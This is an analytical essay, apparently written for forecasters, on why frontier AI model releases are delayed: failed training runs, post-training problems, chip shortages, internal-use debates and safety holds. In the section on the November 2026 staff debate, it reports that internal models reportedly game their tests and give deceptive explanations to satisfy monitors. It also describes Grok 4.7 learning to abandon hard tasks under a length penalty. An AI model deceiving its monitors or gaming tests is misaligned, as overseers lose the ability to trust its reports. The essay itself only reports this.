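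The next DeepSeek model could run into the same problem. Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in June 2026, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that he wants to train on more domestic chips and expects Huawei to start delivering them as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Radar Digital's *DeepSeek V5 could be trained with Huawei Ascend 950 in 2027* gives a target of 2027 for the model after V4, but DeepSeek hasn't confirmed it.

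### How Behemoth went wrong

A training run can also finish and still be a failure. According to Lockwood's online notes, *Llama 4*, Meta's Behemoth had 2 trillion parameters (weights) and was trained on 32,000 chips and over 30 trillion tokens (word fragments). In *Meta Superintelligence*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) blamed the failure on poor data, badly organised experiments and two design choices. They presented this as their belief, and Meta has not confirmed it, but it is the most detailed public account of a failed frontier model.

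One of the design choices concerned attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 80,000 tokens needs about 3.2 billion. Meta used chunked attention, which cuts the text into blocks and compares tokens only within a block. With blocks of 8,000 tokens, the same text needs about 320 million comparisons, a tenth as many. But token 8,001 starts a new block, so it isn't compared with token 8,000. Some layers of Behemoth did compare tokens across the whole text, but Patel and colleagues thought this wasn't enough for a model that has to reason at length, because its chain of thought would continue from one block into the next. They also believed that Meta lacked the tests that would have revealed the problem in time.

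The other choice concerned routing. Behemoth contains 16 subnetworks called experts, and a router decides which of them process each token. Usually the router picks the best K experts for every token, which can leave some experts overloaded and others undertrained. Meta started with the reverse, expert choice, in which the router picks the best N tokens for every expert. With T tokens and E experts,

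N = K × T / E

so 1,600 tokens, 16 experts and one expert per token give each expert exactly 100 tokens. This keeps the chips evenly busy during training. But a model in use writes one token at a time, and then an expert has almost nothing to choose from. Meta switched to the usual method partway through the run. Models that start with expert choice often need such a switch, but in this case, the analysts wrote, the result was clearly worse than a model trained the usual way from the start.

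Meta also switched its data mid-run from public web collections to pages gathered by its own crawler, and had trouble cleaning and deduplicating the new pages. Mistakes in design or data are hard to repair afterwards because their effects are in the weights. Post-training can hide some of these effects, but to remove the rest, the developer has to repeat much of the pretraining, which could take months for a model of this size.

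### Gains too small to justify the name

A developer whose model is only slightly better than its predecessor has to decide whether to release it at all. A larger model costs more to run, so customers need a reason to pay for it, and a famous name raises expectations further.

Meta internally planned to release Behemoth in April 2025, to coincide with its first AI conference for developers, according to Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model Behemoth, says WSJ*. It then moved the release to June, and later to the autumn or beyond. At the time of the second delay, some employees doubted whether the model's gains justified releasing it at all, the Wall Street Journal's sources said. TechRepublic's *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* reported that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team. Meta had publicly said that Behemoth beat rival models on certain tests, so a company's benchmark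 scores are poor evidence that a model is ready.

Meta never released Behemoth. By July 2025 it had finished training the model but delayed the release because of disappointing internal results, and testing stopped when the company set up its new Superintelligence Lab, according to New York Times reporting summarised in TechCrunch's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. A Meta spokesperson did not comment on Behemoth's future but said the company hadn't released everything it had developed in the past. In June 2026, Miami Herald's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta face first tough test after layoffs* reported that Meta had abandoned the model in 2025. Meta seems not to have formally cancelled Behemoth, but testing has stopped and a new model family has replaced it, so forecasters can reasonably assume it won't be released. Some of the work still reached users through the smaller Maverick and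 Scout, which Meta trained using Behemoth's outputs, as Patel and colleagues explained.

OpenAI originally planned to launch GPT-5 by mid-2024, according to The Decoder. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that development of the model, code-named Orion, was behind schedule. In February 2025 Altman announced that Orion would be released as GPT-4.5 and that GPT-5 would follow some months later. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had a usable model but didn't think it was good enough to be called GPT-5. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, more than a year later than originally planned.

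OpenAI had also misjudged its own progress for a time. While preparing GPT-4.5, researchers measured how well experimental models predicted the company's internal code, which they assumed no model had seen, and the results were promising. Midway through a run, they found that parts of this code had been copied from public sources, so the model was reproducing memorised code, according to Patel and colleagues. A company can set an internal date in good faith based on such a test.

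Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, a larger version of a model it was already selling. In May 2025, such cases led some people to suspect a general slowdown. TechRepublic quoted an outside researcher who thought progress was quite small across all the labs. The models those labs have released since then don't support his view, and one company's failed model was weak evidence about its rivals.

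### Post-training that takes longer than planned

Post-training is harder to schedule than pretraining. Pretraining uses a planned amount of data, so engineers can estimate when it will end. Reinforcement learning continues until the model behaves well enough, and each fix can create a new fault.

Musk had promised Grok 4.7 for 12 September 2026, then said it needed a few more days. The likely cause was too heavy a penalty for long answers, according to *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Developers use such penalties because every token costs money. If, for example, a correct answer earns 1 point and every 1,000 tokens deducts 0.01 points, a hard task that takes 60,000 tokens and succeeds half the time earns 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 points on average. Giving up at once earns 0, so the model learns to give up. Grok 4.7 abandoned hard tasks too early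 and didn't check its work carefully, so xAI presumably had to adjust the penalty and train it further.

Its successor, Grok 4.8, took longer. In mid-September Musk said that it would finish pretraining that week and begin reinforcement learning. Eight weeks later, on 10 November, he wrote that its test results were only "starting to climb". Musk is unusual among executives in explaining such delays himself. The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite* quoted his two reasons: the examples used to teach the model to follow instructions had needed a lot of cleaning, and xAI had rewritten the software for reinforcement learning and inference from scratch, which "took some extra time". He planned to give the model to some users that week but set no date for a general release.

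Meta also had a long post-training phase with a model code-named Avocado. CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025), citing unnamed people, reported that many employees had expected the model by the end of 2025, but that by December the plan was for the first quarter of 2026. A Meta spokesperson replied that training was "going according to plan" with "no meaningful timing changes". The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year* reported that Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said in January that the new lab's first models were very good but still needed significant post-training. He did not name the models.

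In March the New York Times, citing three sources, reported that Meta had delayed Avocado again, from the middle of that month to May at the earliest. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*, the model had beaten Google's Gemini 2.5 in internal tests but not Gemini 3.0, and Meta's leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini. Meta's spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the delay to Reuters, but promised a good model and news "very soon".

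Meta released the model as Muse Spark on 8 April, about three and a half weeks later than the March plan but more than three weeks earlier than the New York Times had suggested. 凤凰网's *Meta弃用“牛油果”“芒果”等AI模型水果代号* (2026), a Chinese report on Meta dropping its fruit code names, confirms that Avocado and Muse Spark are the same model.

### The dates for Grok 5

No model has a longer list of public dates than Grok 5.

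| Statement | What Musk or xAI said | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Aug 2025 | out before the end of 2025 | IBTimes UK |
| Nov 2025 | out in the first quarter of 2026 | IBTimes UK; Omni |
| Jan 2026 | "currently in training", no date | LatestLY |
| 1 May 2026 | to follow Grok 4.4 and 4.5, in versions of 6 and 10 trillion parameters | MindStudio |
| by Aug 2026 | out before the end of 2026, after Grok 4.6 and 4.7 | CometAPI |
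| 10 Nov 2026 | should surpass Claude Opus 5.5 in "2 or 3 months" | IBTimes UK |

The January entry comes from LatestLY's *Grok 5 Release in 2026*, which quoted xAI's announcement of a $20 billion funding round. The November 2026 statement is more a prediction about quality than a launch date. If Musk meant that the public would have the model by then, the release would fall between 10 January and 10 February 2027, missing the previous target. There was no sign of a release by 5 December. The dates Musk gave in August 2025, November 2025 and November 2026 were all two to five months away at the time.

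Musk and xAI have not explained the delay, and there is little evidence for any of the possible reasons. They said in November 2025 and again in January 2026 that Grok 5 was already in training, and a single training run rarely lasts a year. The company may have restarted the run or switched to the 10-trillion-parameter version, which would have meant training a bigger network from scratch. Hardware could also be a reason, since a SpaceX filing, as described by CometAPI, links Grok 5 to Colossus II, a computing cluster that the company is still expanding. xAI may also need to test the new software behind Grok 4.8 first.

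Musk met his August 2026 deadline for Grok 4.6, which came out on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). He missed his date for Grok 4.7, so he has now missed four of five firm deadlines, leaving aside the unclear case of Grok 4.4. Adding these two models raises the overall count of slips from two in 24 models to three in 26, or 12%. Both were modest updates, and Grok 4.7's first delay lasted days, whereas Grok 5 is a much larger step and has missed its deadline by most of a year.

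### A finished model without an API

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Anyone could use it in the Meta AI app, but only selected partners could build on it through an API, in what Meta called a "private preview" (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Two days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, told developers that the API was "coming soon".

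An API takes work that an app doesn't. The company has to issue keys, measure each customer's use, charge for it and stop one customer from crowding out the rest. Changing the interface later also breaks the products other firms have built on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had all this in place and usually opened the API on launch day. Meta had mostly released its earlier models as downloads that developers ran on their own machines, but they couldn't do that with Muse Spark.

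The API's planned release slipped from April to May and then to June, according to the Miami Herald. On 3 June a Meta spokesman said it was due that month. Meta opened the API on 9 July with an improved model, Muse Spark 1.1, according to CNA's *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.1 with preview open to developers*. That was 92 days after the original Muse Spark launched and nine days after the end of June, Meta's only public deadline. The release was a preview for developers in the United States, who got $20 of free credit. After that, Meta charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens.

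The cause of the delay is less certain than the dates. The Miami Herald, relying on people cited by Reuters, attributed it to software bugs and infrastructure problems found in testing. But The Next Web's *Meta keeps delaying the Muse Spark API developers were promised* stated that neither Meta nor the Wall Street Journal's sources had given a reason. Bugs are plausible in a company's first paid API for its own model. "Infrastructure" could also cover a shortage of chips, which is a different problem from software bugs.

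### How far to trust reports from inside

In Meta's three cases, the unnamed employees were right that the product was running late. Behemoth missed June and the autumn, Avocado missed the middle of March, and the API missed June as well. Employees can see that a team has missed an internal deadline, and there is little room to misunderstand it. (This record probably flatters them a little, because few journalists go back to a rumoured delay that never happened.)

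Insiders can also be right about quality. In March, the New York Times's sources named programming as one of Avocado's weak points. At the launch in April, Meta acknowledged gaps in coding and in long autonomous tasks, as Kahn noted.

Their new dates deserve much less trust. "May at the earliest" was wrong by more than three weeks, and Behemoth, which was expected in "fall or later", was never released. A source may describe the current plan accurately, but the company can change it the following week. The explanations are even less reliable, because an employee may know only one team's side of a failure and may want to blame another team. The Financial Times account of DeepSeek's training problems is better supported than most, because other outlets, citing other sources, later described the same difficulty with Chinese chips.

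Company replies also need careful reading. Meta's statement in December 2025 that there had been no "meaningful" changes was almost impossible to disprove, because Meta had never published a schedule. Avocado then came out eight days after the end of the quarter that CNBC's sources had named. But the reply "very soon" was a better guide in March than the newspaper's date, and in June the spokesman was wrong by only nine days. A lack of comment is little help in predicting a release, since Meta declined to comment on Behemoth, which it dropped, and DeepSeek didn't comment on V4, which it released that same month.

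The number of articles reporting a delay is a poor measure of the evidence for it. *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) and articles in Capital Brief, TechRepublic and PYMNTS all covered Behemoth's move to the autumn, and all relied on the same Wall Street Journal story. A forecaster should count them as one report, which justifies lowering the odds of a release in the next few weeks but not adopting the new date.

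## Computing capacity: too little to serve users, or kept for internal use

A developer may delay a finished model because it lacks the chips to serve customers, or because it has enough chips but would rather use them for research or its own products. News stories tend to call both situations a shortage of compute, the industry's word for computing power.

The difference matters to forecasters because the delay is likely to end for different reasons in each case. A developer that lacks capacity should release the model soon after it gets more chips, but one that prefers to use its chips for research may use the new ones for that too, and release the model only when selling it looks more attractive, perhaps because a rival is taking its customers. The two cases overlap, since almost any developer could serve a new model by taking chips from other work. A company that says it has no capacity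 usually means that it has none left after the work it considers more important.

### Why chips ran short in 2026

How many people a chip can serve depends heavily on what those people are doing. To write one token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory, and a single reading can serve many users at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each reading takes just under a millisecond, whether one user is waiting or several hundred. Extra users therefore add little time until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, which happens at about 870 users if each request contains 8,000 tokens, or about 130 if each contains 25,000.

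AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, process much more text than chatbots. Epoch AI estimated that all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000. A customer who switches from chatting to running an agent can therefore use up to 40 times as much capacity for an answer of the same length, so a developer can run short of capacity even if it gains no customers.

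In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated world demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, a range too wide to show whether the world was already short of chips. But demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, so demand per unit of capacity was nearly tripling each year. At those rates, even a fivefold surplus of capacity would disappear in about 18 months.

Individual companies were short of computing capacity well before then. A Wall Street Journal story from April, republished by Hindustan Times as *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, reported that traffic through OpenAI's API had risen from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026. Renting a Blackwell chip cost $4.08 an hour, up 48% in two months. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April,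 and the company couldn't keep up with demand. Its API was down for about 23 hours in the 90 days to 8 April, an uptime of 98.95%. The 99.99% uptime that software companies commonly promise would have allowed 13 minutes of downtime.

Developers run short of capacity partly because they have to order it long before they know how much they will need. In *The Compute Crunch*, Ojha quotes Amodei's explanation that a data centre takes a year or two to build and reserve. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year. If he assumed this would continue, he would have to order enough capacity to support $1 trillion of annual revenue by the end of 2027, but if the growth then stopped, the company could not pay for it. A cautious developer therefore orders less than its most optimistic forecast requires, and runs short if that forecast comes true.

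Supply has since grown quickly. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of the estimate, gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. The figure is for theoretical capacity, and in a test with one real model, the newest Blackwell chips produced about half the calculated output. The 4.6-fold growth is less than half the growth in demand that Epoch AI estimated in May.

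Growth in computing power will probably slow, too. By the same calculation, a top Blackwell chip can do eight times as much of this work as the H200, an older Nvidia chip, but Blackwell's successor will do only about 2.2 times as much as Blackwell. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* breaks the yearly tripling of developers' computing power into three factors: 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories and 1.8 from factory capacity that used to make chips for other devices. The last factor will reach a limit around the end of 2027, because AI will by then take 86% of one leading production line. Without that factor, computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year.

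There are some doubts about how long the demand will last. In late November, Altman said that supply was still behind demand in the short run but warned that several chipmakers might be counting on the same few customers, according to Fakti.bg's Bulgarian report *Шефът на OpenAI охлади свръхочакванията на производителите на чипове*. The short-run shortage is the relevant part for a release due in the next few months. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated the same month, also describes demand as continuing to outstrip supply.

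### Rationing instead of delay

GPT-4.5 is the best-documented case of a launch limited by a shortage of chips. OpenAI released it on 27 February 2025 to developers and to subscribers on its $200-a-month Pro plan, but not to the much larger number on the $20 Plus plan. Altman wrote on X that day that OpenAI had wanted to release it to both plans together, but had been growing fast and was "out of GPUs", the graphics processors that run most AI models. He said the company would add tens of thousands of them the following week and then give Plus subscribers access. It began doing so on 5 March, six days after the launch.

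His explanation is unusually easy to believe because he named the missing resource and said when it would arrive, and the wait ended then. Under the definitions used here, GPT-4.5 wasn't late, because anyone could buy the Pro plan or API access on the first day. But most of OpenAI's paying customers waited about a week.

OpenAI also used price to limit demand for GPT-4.5. It charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which was 30 and 15 times its prices for GPT-4o, its main model at the time. At launch, the company said it was still deciding whether to keep such a compute-intensive model in the API or use the capacity to build future models. In April 2025 it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API, and did so that July.

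Developers mostly handled the 2026 shortage by limiting use of products they had already released. Anthropic tightened its usage limits during weekday peak hours. Microsoft's GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to its programming assistant on 20 April, according to an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times as *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reported that OpenAI had moved business customers of its coding tool Codex from a flat price per message to a price per token.

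OpenAI went furthest by closing Sora, its video generator. The web and app versions were to go offline on 26 April and the API in September. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI closed it partly to free chips for coding and business products built on a new model, code-named Spud. It seems likely that Spud was GPT-5.5, which came out three days before the app was due to close. If so, OpenAI gave up an old product to help launch a new model.

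OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still released five of their leading models between early February and late April. Anthropic released two of them in the same months that its service kept failing. No chip shortage has been shown to have caused any of the slips counted earlier.

A shortage of computing capacity is therefore a weak reason to expect a late release, at least from a developer that already has paying customers. It is a better reason to expect high prices, tight usage limits and a staggered release. But outsiders can't see delays to launches that were never announced, and there were probably some. Shortly after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had better models that it couldn't offer because it lacked the capacity.

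### What a chip-hour earns

To decide whether to sell a finished model or keep the chips for something else, a developer has to compare what an hour on one chip would earn in each use. The value of an hour of serving is the number of tokens the chip can generate in that time multiplied by the price per token. The value of an hour of research is the profit from having the next model a month sooner, divided by the number of chip-hours needed to gain that month.

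The figures below are invented, for a developer that can't get more chips in time. Otherwise, it could rent more and put them to every profitable use.

| Case | Serving the new model | Serving the old model | Research | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 million tokens at $20 per million = $20 | 2 million tokens at $5 per million = $10 | $1.5 billion ÷ 100 million hours = $15 | New model |
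| Research gets twice as productive | $20 | $10 | $1.5 billion ÷ 50 million hours = $30 | Research |
| A rival sells an equally good model | 1 million tokens at $12 per million = $12 | 2 million tokens at $2 per million = $4 | $15 | Research |

The chip's rent is left out because the developer pays it however it uses the chip. The $20 figure is roughly realistic. The Dwarkesh Podcast puts Anthropic's profit margin on serving its Fable model at probably more than 80%, and at that margin a chip-hour that costs $4 brings in at least $20.

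In the starting case, the developer should release the new model using chips taken from the old one rather than from research, because research earns more than the old model does. In the second case, gaining a month takes 50 million chip-hours instead of 100 million, and that change alone makes research worth more than any sale at these prices. Outsiders have almost no way to check the chip-hour figure, and a company's own researchers may not know it within a factor of two.

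Averages like these overstate the case for withholding a model, because some customers will pay more than others. Suppose a few firms would pay $60 per million tokens for the new model. Serving them earns $60 per chip-hour, twice the value of research even in the second case. The chips can also come from the least promising experiments, which may be worth far less than the average of $30. A developer short of chips therefore does better with a small, expensive launch, as OpenAI chose for GPT-4.5, than with no launch. A chip shortage alone doesn't justify withholding the model entirely.

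The third case also leaves out the later business lost when customers go to the rival, where they may stay for years. If each chip-hour of serving keeps customers whose later business is worth $5, the new model earns $17 per chip-hour instead of $12, and releasing it is again the best choice.

A developer with spare chips can also rent them to a competitor, as SpaceX, which owns xAI, has done. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about as much computing power as 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and xAI had used the equivalent of only 600,000 to 700,000 at the end of 2025. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for another 110,000 chips, or about $11 per chip-hour. SpaceX evidently expected to earn less by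 using the chips for Grok.

Grok 5 was already overdue when SpaceX made the deal with Anthropic. This makes a general shortage of chips a less likely cause of the delay, although a very large training run may need the newer chips in Colossus 2.

Internal use is growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month. This leaves less capacity to serve customers, even when researchers and customers use the same model. But the balance seems to have moved towards customers. About a quarter of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024 went to running models, and a guess on Dwarkesh Podcast in July 2026 was that the share had reached half or more. Developers would rather avoid such a high share because it leaves less compute for training.

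### Could a model be too valuable to sell?

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argued in July 2026 that developers might, for competitive reasons, stop selling their best models. A company with a long lead can charge a high price for access to its model. When five or six companies have nearly equal models, that price falls, and most of the profit goes to whoever makes the best products. A company with a narrow lead might then keep its newest model to itself and use it to build software that competitors with older models can't match.

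The argument for keeping a model for internal use depends on the developer being able to earn more with it than any customer could, which often won't be the case. A drug company has laboratories, patents and trial data that OpenAI doesn't, so it may earn more from the same chip-hour and be willing to pay more for it. High value raises a model's price but doesn't by itself stop its sale. Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that a chip running the equivalent of a human software engineer should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the market rate at the time. Many present customers couldn't afford that price, but the richest would still buy.

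Selling access to a model can also help rivals directly, which is a stronger reason to keep it for internal use. Rivals can train their own models on its answers or use it to speed up their research, and the price per token doesn't reflect the harm this does to the seller.

The main objection is that developers need the money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Big Technology itself conceded that holding back the best models would probably destroy the companies' API revenue as they prepared to go public.

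A commenter under *Model access for third-parties*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, raised the same problem, asking how revenue could keep growing exponentially without better models to sell. Another commenter replied that a company could keep its largest model and use it to train smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Meta did much the same with Behemoth, so this is feasible. But Meta's smaller models had to compete with the models its rivals were selling, and any other company's smaller models would have to do the same.

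Those rivals have been very close. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the best models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between late April and late July 2026 were within a point and a half of each other:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 |
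| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 |

If either company had kept its model for internal use, customers could have bought one about as good from the other. Withholding a model would become more attractive if one company pulled well ahead, or if all of them stopped releasing models at once.

No company has confirmed that it kept a finished model from customers because the chips were worth more in research or in its own products. Altman rejected the idea in July 2026, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands". His August 2025 remark about capacity comes closest to an admission, but he was describing a shortage. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, also described a shortage in 2026, when she spoke of "very tough trades" over projects the company wasn't pursuing for lack of compute. Some people suspect that chips were part of the reason Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos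 Preview, though the company has not said so.

The lack of a confirmation is only modest evidence, because a company would gain little by telling customers that it had better uses for its chips than serving them. The release record is more persuasive. *Model access for third-parties* gave perhaps a 10% chance that the models of mid-2026 would be the last generation that anyone could buy. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since put stronger models on general sale.

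### How far public models lag behind internal ones

The same author estimated that public models would probably lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. Before Mythos, by this account, the lag had lasted weeks, and the public and internal models differed so little that outsiders lost almost nothing by using the public one. The author expected lags to grow, mainly because governments would become more involved and more capable models would need more testing and safeguards.

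These are one person's guesses, and the earlier lags weren't always so short. OpenAI showed o3 in December 2024 and released it 117 days later, and Anthropic held Mythos back for about as long. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only 13 days after its limited preview, although its staff must have had the model for longer.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of how much capability such a lag represents. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and Epoch AI still gave that rate in November 2026. A lag of four months is therefore worth

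14 × 4/12 ≈ 4.7 points

| Lag | Points on the index |
|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 0.8 |
| 3 months | 3.5 |
| 4 months | 4.7 |
| 6 months | 7.0 |

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, so 4.7 points is more than twice the gap between the two leading companies' models at that time. A 4.7-point difference is still hard to measure. The 90% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, is about six points wide.

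OpenAI's o3 can be used to check the yearly rate against real scores. When OpenAI showed o3 in December 2024, the best model on general sale was its own o1, which scored 142.7. The version of o3 released 117 days later, in April 2025, scored 147.1. The 4.4-point difference is very close to what the yearly rate predicts for that period. OpenAI kept working on o3 between the two dates, so the gap between o1 and o3 in December may have been different.

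The conversion assumes steady progress, but the latest models have improved faster. The record score was 162.5 in June 2026 and, according to Globaia, 174 by late in the year. If the new record dates from the release of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, a four-month lag at the pace of those five months would equal about nine points. That estimate is probably too high, because Epoch AI changed its scoring method in early November and the older and newer figures aren't fully comparable.

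A lag of fixed length also matters more if progress accelerates. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with a forecast of how much AI will speed up software research. In June 2028, insiders would work 2.8 times as fast as they would without AI, and outsiders with models three months older would work about twice as fast. By February 2029, insiders would work 84 times as fast and outsiders nine times. The forecast is very speculative, but the gap would widen under any accelerating trend.

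The gap that Axios' sources described in November 2026 sounds larger than 4.7 points. Both accounts could be right, because the index consists of benchmarks, and a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may have abilities that these tests hardly measure. The sources also knew the internal models first-hand, whereas the estimate of three to six months dates from June.

### The staff debate of November 2026

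The debate over keeping future models internal was part of a wider dispute among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources. Some thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Business Today described a milder proposal to offer the models' abilities only through particular business, scientific and mathematical applications, so the public would never have the full model.

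The staff gave safety reasons. They worried about models that game their tests and models that conceal their reasoning. According to Daily Sabah's summary, the most advanced internal systems reportedly produce deceptive explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Neither that summary nor Business Today's mentions a shortage of chips or suggests that the models would earn more inside the company.

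Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. If they meant that executives would release models too soon, they were assuming that companies profit by selling models, which contradicts the theory that the best models are too valuable to sell. Anthropic's spokesperson seemed to make the same assumption, telling Axios that the company might slow down or hold back releases even when this was costly. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

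Neither company has adopted an internal-only policy. If one did, outsiders would struggle to distinguish it from a decision to save chips, because in both cases the company's researchers would use the model while the public waited. The debate is a reason for forecasters to give some weight to the possibility that a developer never sells a particular internal model, even if it has plenty of capacity to serve it.

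## Holding a release for safety testing and safeguards

A developer holds a release for safety reasons when a finished or nearly finished model does badly in its safety tests, or when the tests aren't complete. Publicly known holds have lasted from about a week to about six months. Several began with no new release date because the developer didn't know how long the fixes would take.

### From a test result to a delay

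A hold usually starts from a safety framework, a policy listing the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and the steps it will take if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares several companies' frameworks, which typically set out when to run the tests (during training, before release and afterwards) and when the company would halt development.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for the abilities of OpenAI's models in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. An ability is High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which can delay a launch. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI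 plans to release it, which can stop training.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership, which is also responsible for revenue, can approve or reject the recommendation, and so decides whether to hold a release. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

Dangerous capabilities delay a release when the safeguards aren't ready. GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity when OpenAI released it in November 2026, but the company announced no delay for that reason, presumably because it had already built most of the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra.

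OpenAI's thresholds are based on what a model can do. The company also runs alignment tests, which check whether a model follows its instructions and reports honestly on its work. A model can fail these tests even if it is no more capable than one already released.

The developer then has several remedies, which take very different amounts of time. Retraining is usually the slowest, since the company has to repeat the tests on the new version. Adding safeguards around the model doesn't change its weights, but makes the product worse for some honest users. OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop a long task, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The quickest remedy is a narrower release. OpenAI also did this with Astra, giving only a small group of users access to the model's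 strongest cybersecurity abilities.

### How long outside evaluators get

Developers often let outside evaluators test a model before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the access times that companies and evaluators have published, mostly in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. For the research, miclchen used Claude and spot-checked the results, which quote the system cards directly.

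The times vary widely. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested two versions of GPT-5.5 over eight days. METR first received a version of GPT-5 four weeks before launch and worked on it for three weeks, apparently the longest access documented for any recent model. (For o3, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR's report gives three weeks. The two agree if OpenAI was counting working days.)

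The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days of testing as "appropriate" for most serious risks and most kinds of test. Twenty business days is four calendar weeks, so allowing that much time would have delayed a past launch by 28 days minus the time between the evaluator's first access and the release. The table gives this delay for six models whose access and release dates are both known.

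| Model | Evaluator | First access | Launch | Days between | Extra days needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | 3 Sep 2024 | 12 Sep 2024 | 9 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 Jul 2025 | 7 Aug 2025 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK institute | 22 Sep 2025 | 29 Sep 2025 | 7 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK institute | 13 Nov 2025 | 24 Nov 2025 | 11 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 24 Jan 2026 | 5 Feb 2026 | 12 | 16 |
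| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 Apr 2026 | 23 Apr 2026 | 21 | 7 |

The median is 16.5 days, so a typical launch would come that much later. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, and a 16-day delay would have lengthened that interval by about a fifth.

This calculation is generous because it assumes that the evaluators could have kept working until launch day. The UK institute had three days with Opus 4.6, which was 17 working days short of the standard. If the institute finished just before launch, meeting the standard would have delayed the release by more than three weeks.

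But a developer could avoid most of the delay by starting tests earlier. OpenAI gave outside testers successive versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before its launch, while training continued. However, the version testers see may behave differently from the one customers get. A sensible compromise would be to start with an early version and save the last week for testing the final one.

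So far, evaluators have had to fit their work to the launch date. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, got its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and a second version two days later. It judged that the experiments it needed would take too long, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model anyway. At least for the models in this list, an unfinished outside test is therefore weak evidence that a launch will slip.

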